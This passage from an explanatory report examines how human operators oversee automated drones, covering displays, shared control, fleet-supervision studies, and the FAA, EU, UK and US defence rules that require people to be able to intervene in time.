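Showing the software's reasoning can backfire if it makes a wrong answer more convincing. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) notes that transparency can make people more inclined to agree with advice. In its experiment, people received automated advice while choosing the best uncrewed vehicle for a task. Transparency made their use of the advice more accurate, but showing the automation's confidence did not. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues review, transparency led pilots to verify proposed plans less.

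An optional checking tool lets the operator test an answer independently. For the delivery drone, it could be a ruler on the map. The operator draws a line from the drone to the customer, and the screen shows how long the trip will take at the current ground speed.

Suppose the wind sensor reads 4 metres per second instead of 10. The range software then calculates a ground speed of 11 metres per second and a time of 273 seconds for the last 3 km, so it recommends continuing. The ruler uses the ground speed from satellite navigation, which is 5 metres per second, and shows 600 seconds. The battery has only 540 seconds left, so the operator can see that the recommendation is wrong.

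The ruler reveals the error because it doesn't use the faulty sensor. A preview of the recommended flight would contain the same error if it relied on the same wind reading.

An optional tool adds no work until the operator opens it, but an operator who trusts the software may never open it. One who does and gets a different answer from the software's still has to decide which to believe. The ruler should therefore show the speed and distance it used, so that the operator can trace the disagreement to the wind reading.

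### Sharing control instead of switching it

These aids help an operator prepare for a handover, but control still passes all at once. Under shared control, both sides act at once, and the simplest method blends their commands:

*u* = (1 − *α*)*H* + *αA*

Here *H* is the operator's command, *A* is the automation's, *u* is the command the drone follows, and *α* is the automation's share, from 0 to 1. A takeover can be gradual. If *α* falls from 1 to 0 over five seconds, the operator can feel how the drone responds before flying it alone. Five seconds is a third of the time available in the crane example, so a gradual takeover is better suited to planned takeovers than to emergencies.

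Blending can turn two good commands into a bad one. Suppose a tree is straight ahead, and the operator steers left at 2 metres per second while the automation steers right at 2. Counting left as negative and setting *α* to 0.5, the result is

0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 = 0,

so the drone flies straight into the tree.

The operator and the automation can also work against each other without the operator realising it. Suppose the automation steers right at 2 metres per second to get back to its route, while the operator wants to drift left at 1 metre per second to look behind a shed. If each command counts for half, the operator has to command 4 metres per second to the left, because 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 2 = −1. If the automation then disengages suddenly, the drone moves left at 4 metres per second, four times as fast as the operator intended.

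A driver who shares a steering wheel with the automation can feel it pushing back, but a drone operator can notice a conflict with the automation only if the stick provides resistance or the screen shows both commands. Delay on the radio link also makes coordination harder. With a one-second delay, an operator watching a drone fly at 15 metres per second is reacting to a position 15 metres behind its actual one.

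The software can also share control by following the operator's command exactly unless it would break a safety limit, and then changing it as little as possible. The autopilot that avoided danger zones in the simulator applied this kind of rule to its own commands. In the tree example, the drone would go left as the operator asked, provided that side was clear. The display should show when the software is changing a command, so that the operator doesn't mistake the correction for a fault.

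### A model city for fifteen drones

An operator with many drones can rarely spend long on any one of them, so a fleet display has to let the operator switch quickly between the whole fleet and a single aircraft. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes such a display for building inspections. The pilot wears a headset and sees a three-dimensional miniature of the city with the drones, their routes and the surfaces already inspected. A flat map and a status list float beside it. The pilot can fly one drone by hand or give it new waypoints while the others continue automatically.

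Early versions zoomed in on a selected drone, rotated the view and followed it. Pilots could take control faster this way, but they said they lost track of the wider mission. The designers replaced these camera movements with a gentler zoom and a marker above the selected drone.

Six experienced pilots used FleetScape in seven-minute simulated missions with three fleet sizes. The researchers froze each mission three times to ask questions.

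| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about mission progress, out of 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Score on questions about drone status, out of 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, out of 10 | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10 drones, close to their fan-out estimate of 10.6. But most of the drop in awareness of drone status came between 5 and 10 drones, so a company that relies on pilots to notice a drone in trouble may need a lower limit.

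The fall in output per drone at 15 drones is less worrying because there were few points left to inspect. The buildings had only 532 inspection points, so if each counted once, 15 drones could cover an average of at most 35.5 each. They reached about 90% of that maximum.

The pilots liked the system, rating its usefulness at 5.33 out of 7 and their intention to use it at 6. But they did not fly the same missions with an ordinary display, so neither these ratings nor the scores in the table can show that FleetScape improves awareness. Larger fleets also had more navigation failures, which gave the pilots more to track.

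### NASA's assistant for wildfire flights

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, NASA researchers Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues compared a control station with and without their assistant. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. The assistant showed the risk to the mission as a number from 0 to 100, with its trend over the last four minutes. When the risk reached 50, the assistant recommended a "play", a ready-made set of actions such as returning a drone to base. Pilots could type "why" to see the reasons.

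| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Acted when one drone's battery drained too fast | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Also gave that drone's route to another drone | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Acted when visibility fell for all four | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-rated awareness, out of 46 | 27.40 | 27.25 |
| Workload score | 22.37 | 20.93 |

The counts for the battery fault suggest that the assistant affected performance, although Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant difference. Eight pilots acted only when they had the assistant, and none acted only without it. If the assistant had no effect, a split this one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.008).

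The pilots' self-ratings did not reflect this. Without the assistant, most pilots failed to notice the draining battery, yet on average they rated their own awareness slightly higher than with it. A company that chose its displays by these ratings alone would have concluded that the assistant did not help.

The pilots rated how well the control station gave them enough awareness to handle unplanned events. On a five-point scale, it scored 4.7 with the assistant and 4.0 without it, a significant difference. Nine of the ten pilots strongly agreed that the assistant was useful for the mission.

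However, the experiment tested only good advice, because the researchers had scripted the assistant's messages to fit each problem. Nine pilots followed the recommended play in both scenarios, and the tenth acted before the recommendation arrived. Only half of the pilots previewed a play before carrying it out, so the others might have missed a mistake in it.

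## What the rules require of the human

The law settles some of these design choices for companies. It may limit how many drones one person can fly, specify who must be on duty, or require a way to stop the machine.

Some rules only require a human to be present, while others require evidence that the human can intervene in time. In the headwind flight, an operator who spends five minutes helping another drone is on duty the whole time, but after those five minutes the first drone can't get back to the depot.

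### One person, one small drone

Part 107, a set of Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules that took effect in 2016, covers most commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds in the United States. Under section 107.35, nobody may pilot or act as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. The pilot must also be able to direct the drone so that the flight complies with the rules.

The one-drone limit is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to count drones, but it doesn't ensure that the pilot is ready to take over. A daydreaming pilot can comply with it, and it stops even pilots who could respond to two drones in time from flying both. The pilot's certificate doesn't show that they can take over either, because applicants pass a written test on subjects such as weather and airspace but don't have to fly a drone for an examiner.

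The FAA can waive the limit if it finds the flights would be safe, so a company must provide evidence only when it wants an exception. High ratios, such as Flytrex's ten drones per pilot, depend on special permission from the FAA.

### From pilot to flight coordinator

In August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine low-altitude flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS). According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the rules would cover work such as deliveries, farming and surveying at or below 400 feet. Some of the aircraft could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load.

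The FAA (2015) proposed certifying the people who fly small drones and saw no need to certify the aircraft as airworthy. Part 108 would shift the emphasis from the people to the aircraft.

| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the drone flies | Within sight, without a waiver | Beyond the operator's sight |
| Drones per person | One, without a waiver | The FAA decides case by case |
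| The person's federal qualification | Remote pilot certificate | None |
| The aircraft | No airworthiness certification | Airworthiness accepted under industry standards |
| Avoiding other aircraft | The pilot or an observer watches the sky | The drone automatically avoids aircraft that cooperate |

The fact sheet describes two jobs. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security and makes sure staff have the right training. Flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Both might have to pass a federal security check that includes fingerprints, but neither would need a pilot certificate, so the government might know little about a coordinator's ability to save a drone.

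Some flights might have no coordinator. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the proposal as requiring a supervisor for every operating company but coordinators for only some. Autonomy Global's trade article *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that one supervisor could oversee a fleet of highly automated drones in some cases, such as when the system had passed a validation check. Some of the experts it consulted found the proposal's distinctions inconsistent.

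Coordinators would do little or no steering. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* compares the job to that of a pilot in command, but with limited access to the controls. The proposal's term for this is "simplified user interaction". The coordinator in the headwind flight could order the drone home but might have no control stick for flying it manually.

The FAA expects the pilot's role to keep shrinking as drones become more autonomous, according to the proposal's preamble, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). The agency also argues that the industry relies on technology partly because nobody on board can take control. This is a good reason to demand reliable automation, but a weaker reason to drop the federal test for the person who supervises it, since Bainbridge argued that highly automated systems may need better-trained operators.

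### Objections to the proposal

Many companies want to keep manual control. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports that industry groups and many operators thought the proposal would effectively rule out direct control by a pilot. In *Part 108 can unlock BVLOS. Let's make sure it works for everyone*, the drone manufacturer DJI points out that people fly most of today's drones by hand and asks the FAA to balance automation with manual control. DJI has a commercial interest, because the proposal would accept only highly automated drones.

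The experiments described earlier don't settle this dispute. A coordinator who never practises manual control may be safer without a joystick. But people using a joystick placed rocks on a small target more reliably than an automated arm did, so manual control could still be useful for the last few metres of a delivery.

Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* explains that each company would define its own training, much as in corporate aviation, which could produce uneven standards. The FAA would require a formal training programme from companies that need an operating certificate, which is for larger or riskier operations. Smaller ones would need only a permit. This follows the FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025), which matches the strictness of oversight to the risk to the public.

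Private pilots object to the proposed right-of-way rules. Drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but some aircraft that don't broadcast would have to yield to drones. According to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to detect and avoid both kinds of aircraft. A human coordinator watching a map would be a poor backup, because they can't intervene to avoid an aircraft the map doesn't show.

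The final rule may answer some of these objections, but the FAA missed its 7 December 2026 deadline to issue it. Ryan reports that on the morning of 8 December the rule was still at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which had been reviewing it since 10 July. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a trade group, urged the government to publish it, saying companies had built their plans around the deadline. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the group had welcomed the proposal as a replacement for a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" that made it hard to expand.

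### What a case-by-case review could ask for

The FAA plans to judge multi-drone proposals individually. This has an advantage over a fixed ratio of drones to operators, because the number of drones one person can safely supervise depends on the weather and the task. The fact sheet doesn't specify what the FAA will ask companies to show, so it's unclear whether the reviews will produce evidence that operators can intervene in time.

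Suppose the agency asked the delivery company to show that operators with ten drones each would handle at least 95% of emergencies correctly and in time. If their true success rate were exactly 95%, they would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in 59 simulated emergencies in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). A run of 59 successes would therefore be fairly strong evidence that they met the standard. For a 99% standard, the company would need a run of 299.

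At ten minutes per test, 59 tests would take about 10 hours. But operators who expect an emergency every ten minutes are unusually alert. If each test followed three uneventful hours, 59 tests would take about 187 hours. A company could do that much testing before putting a large fleet into service, though perhaps not after every software update. The tests would also have to include storms and other events that affect many drones at once.

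Once flights began, the proposal would require companies to report unplanned landings and losses of control or communication, and to keep records of the staff assigned to each flight. An investigator could use these records to work out how many drones a coordinator was overseeing when one came down. But the fact sheet doesn't list requests for help or response times among the things a company must report. Without those, the FAA would learn about many failed interventions but little about how close the successful ones came to failing.

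### Europe and Britain

The European Union's main drone regulation, 2019/947, defines an operation as autonomous if the remote pilot can't intervene. A drone is automatic if it follows a programmed route and the pilot can intervene, according to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A flight doesn't become autonomous merely because the radio link fails and the drone carries out its emergency plan.

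In the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights without advance permission, the remote pilot must be able to keep control of the drone except when the link is lost. EASA doesn't allow autonomous operations in this category because the category's checks on aircraft aren't thorough enough. Companies can seek permission for autonomous operations in the "specific" category, which involves a risk assessment. They must then assign the remote pilot's responsibilities for every phase of the flight.

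The usual method for that assessment, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), requires an evaluation of whether the control station suits the people using it. For lower-risk operations, the company can do this by inspection or analysis. At the next level, the company must use demonstrations or simulations.

SORA also sets time limits for avoiding other aircraft. The drone must carry out a pilot's command within 5 seconds where the risk of meeting another aircraft is low, and within 3 seconds where it is medium. These limits cover the link and the drone's response but not the time the pilot takes to notice the danger and decide what to do. The drone in the crane example could meet a 3-second limit and still hit the crane, because the link took 1 second but the operator took 11.

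At the medium level, the company must also assess whether anything about the interface could prevent the pilot from making a timely decision. This comes closer than Part 107 to requiring evidence that the pilot can intervene in time, but the company is assessing the interface rather than measuring the pilot's performance.

Britain kept the EU regulation after Brexit, so its civil remote pilots have broadly the same duty to be able to intervene. The UK Civil Aviation Authority introduced a British version of SORA in 2025.

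Britain's military regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, has separate rules. Captain Joe Dransfield of the Royal Navy explains in *Drone Regulations* that it deliberately moved away from applying crewed-aircraft rules to drones because they have nobody on board to injure. That justifies less protection for the aircraft itself, but timely intervention is just as necessary when there are people underneath, as there might have been when the Orca delivery drone fell into a public wood near Coventry.

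### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers many of the problems that human factors researchers study. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, the people doing this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
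- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Few laws name automation bias. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does, but it only requires that people be able to stay aware of the bias. It doesn't require a test of whether they reject wrong recommendations.

The requirement for a safe state is more useful for drones than a requirement for a simple stop button would be, because a multirotor falls when its motors stop.

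Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit for a person to respond. It does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", which gives a regulator grounds to ask whether they can intervene in time. The provider must assess in its technical documentation what oversight the system needs, and organisations that use the system must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company could meet much of this with a manual and a job description, without measuring how long a person takes to intervene.

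For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police and border work. The second person adds little protection if both accept the software's answer without checking it.

Article 14 affects drones mostly indirectly. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also leaves the safety of civil aircraft, including drones, to aviation law. The European Commission must take Article 14 into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components, but the article doesn't apply directly to those components. It could apply directly to other software on a drone, such as a system that identifies faces in the drone's video.

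As passed, the Act applied Article 14 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as biometric identification, from August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late.

### Judgement over the use of force

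The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that no single level of judgement suits every situation. It also said that human judgement covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control.

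The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. This category probably includes the jam-resistant attack drones described earlier, whose operators exercise their judgement before the handover.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets but, by definition, must be designed so that the operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon malfunctions. The directive doesn't specify how many seconds the operator should have or how often they must succeed in stopping an attack in time.

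The directive also requires evidence, including realistic tests of whether the weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. According to *GURU*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires AI used for national security to be controllable and rigorously tested.

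Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from these reviews, because those attacks can arrive too fast for a person to approve each response. That speed also leaves the supervisor little time to notice a mistake. The Patriot system had human operators when it shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq.

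The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. Operators may then have had little time to train with the new weapon, so the department would have less evidence that they could stop it in time.
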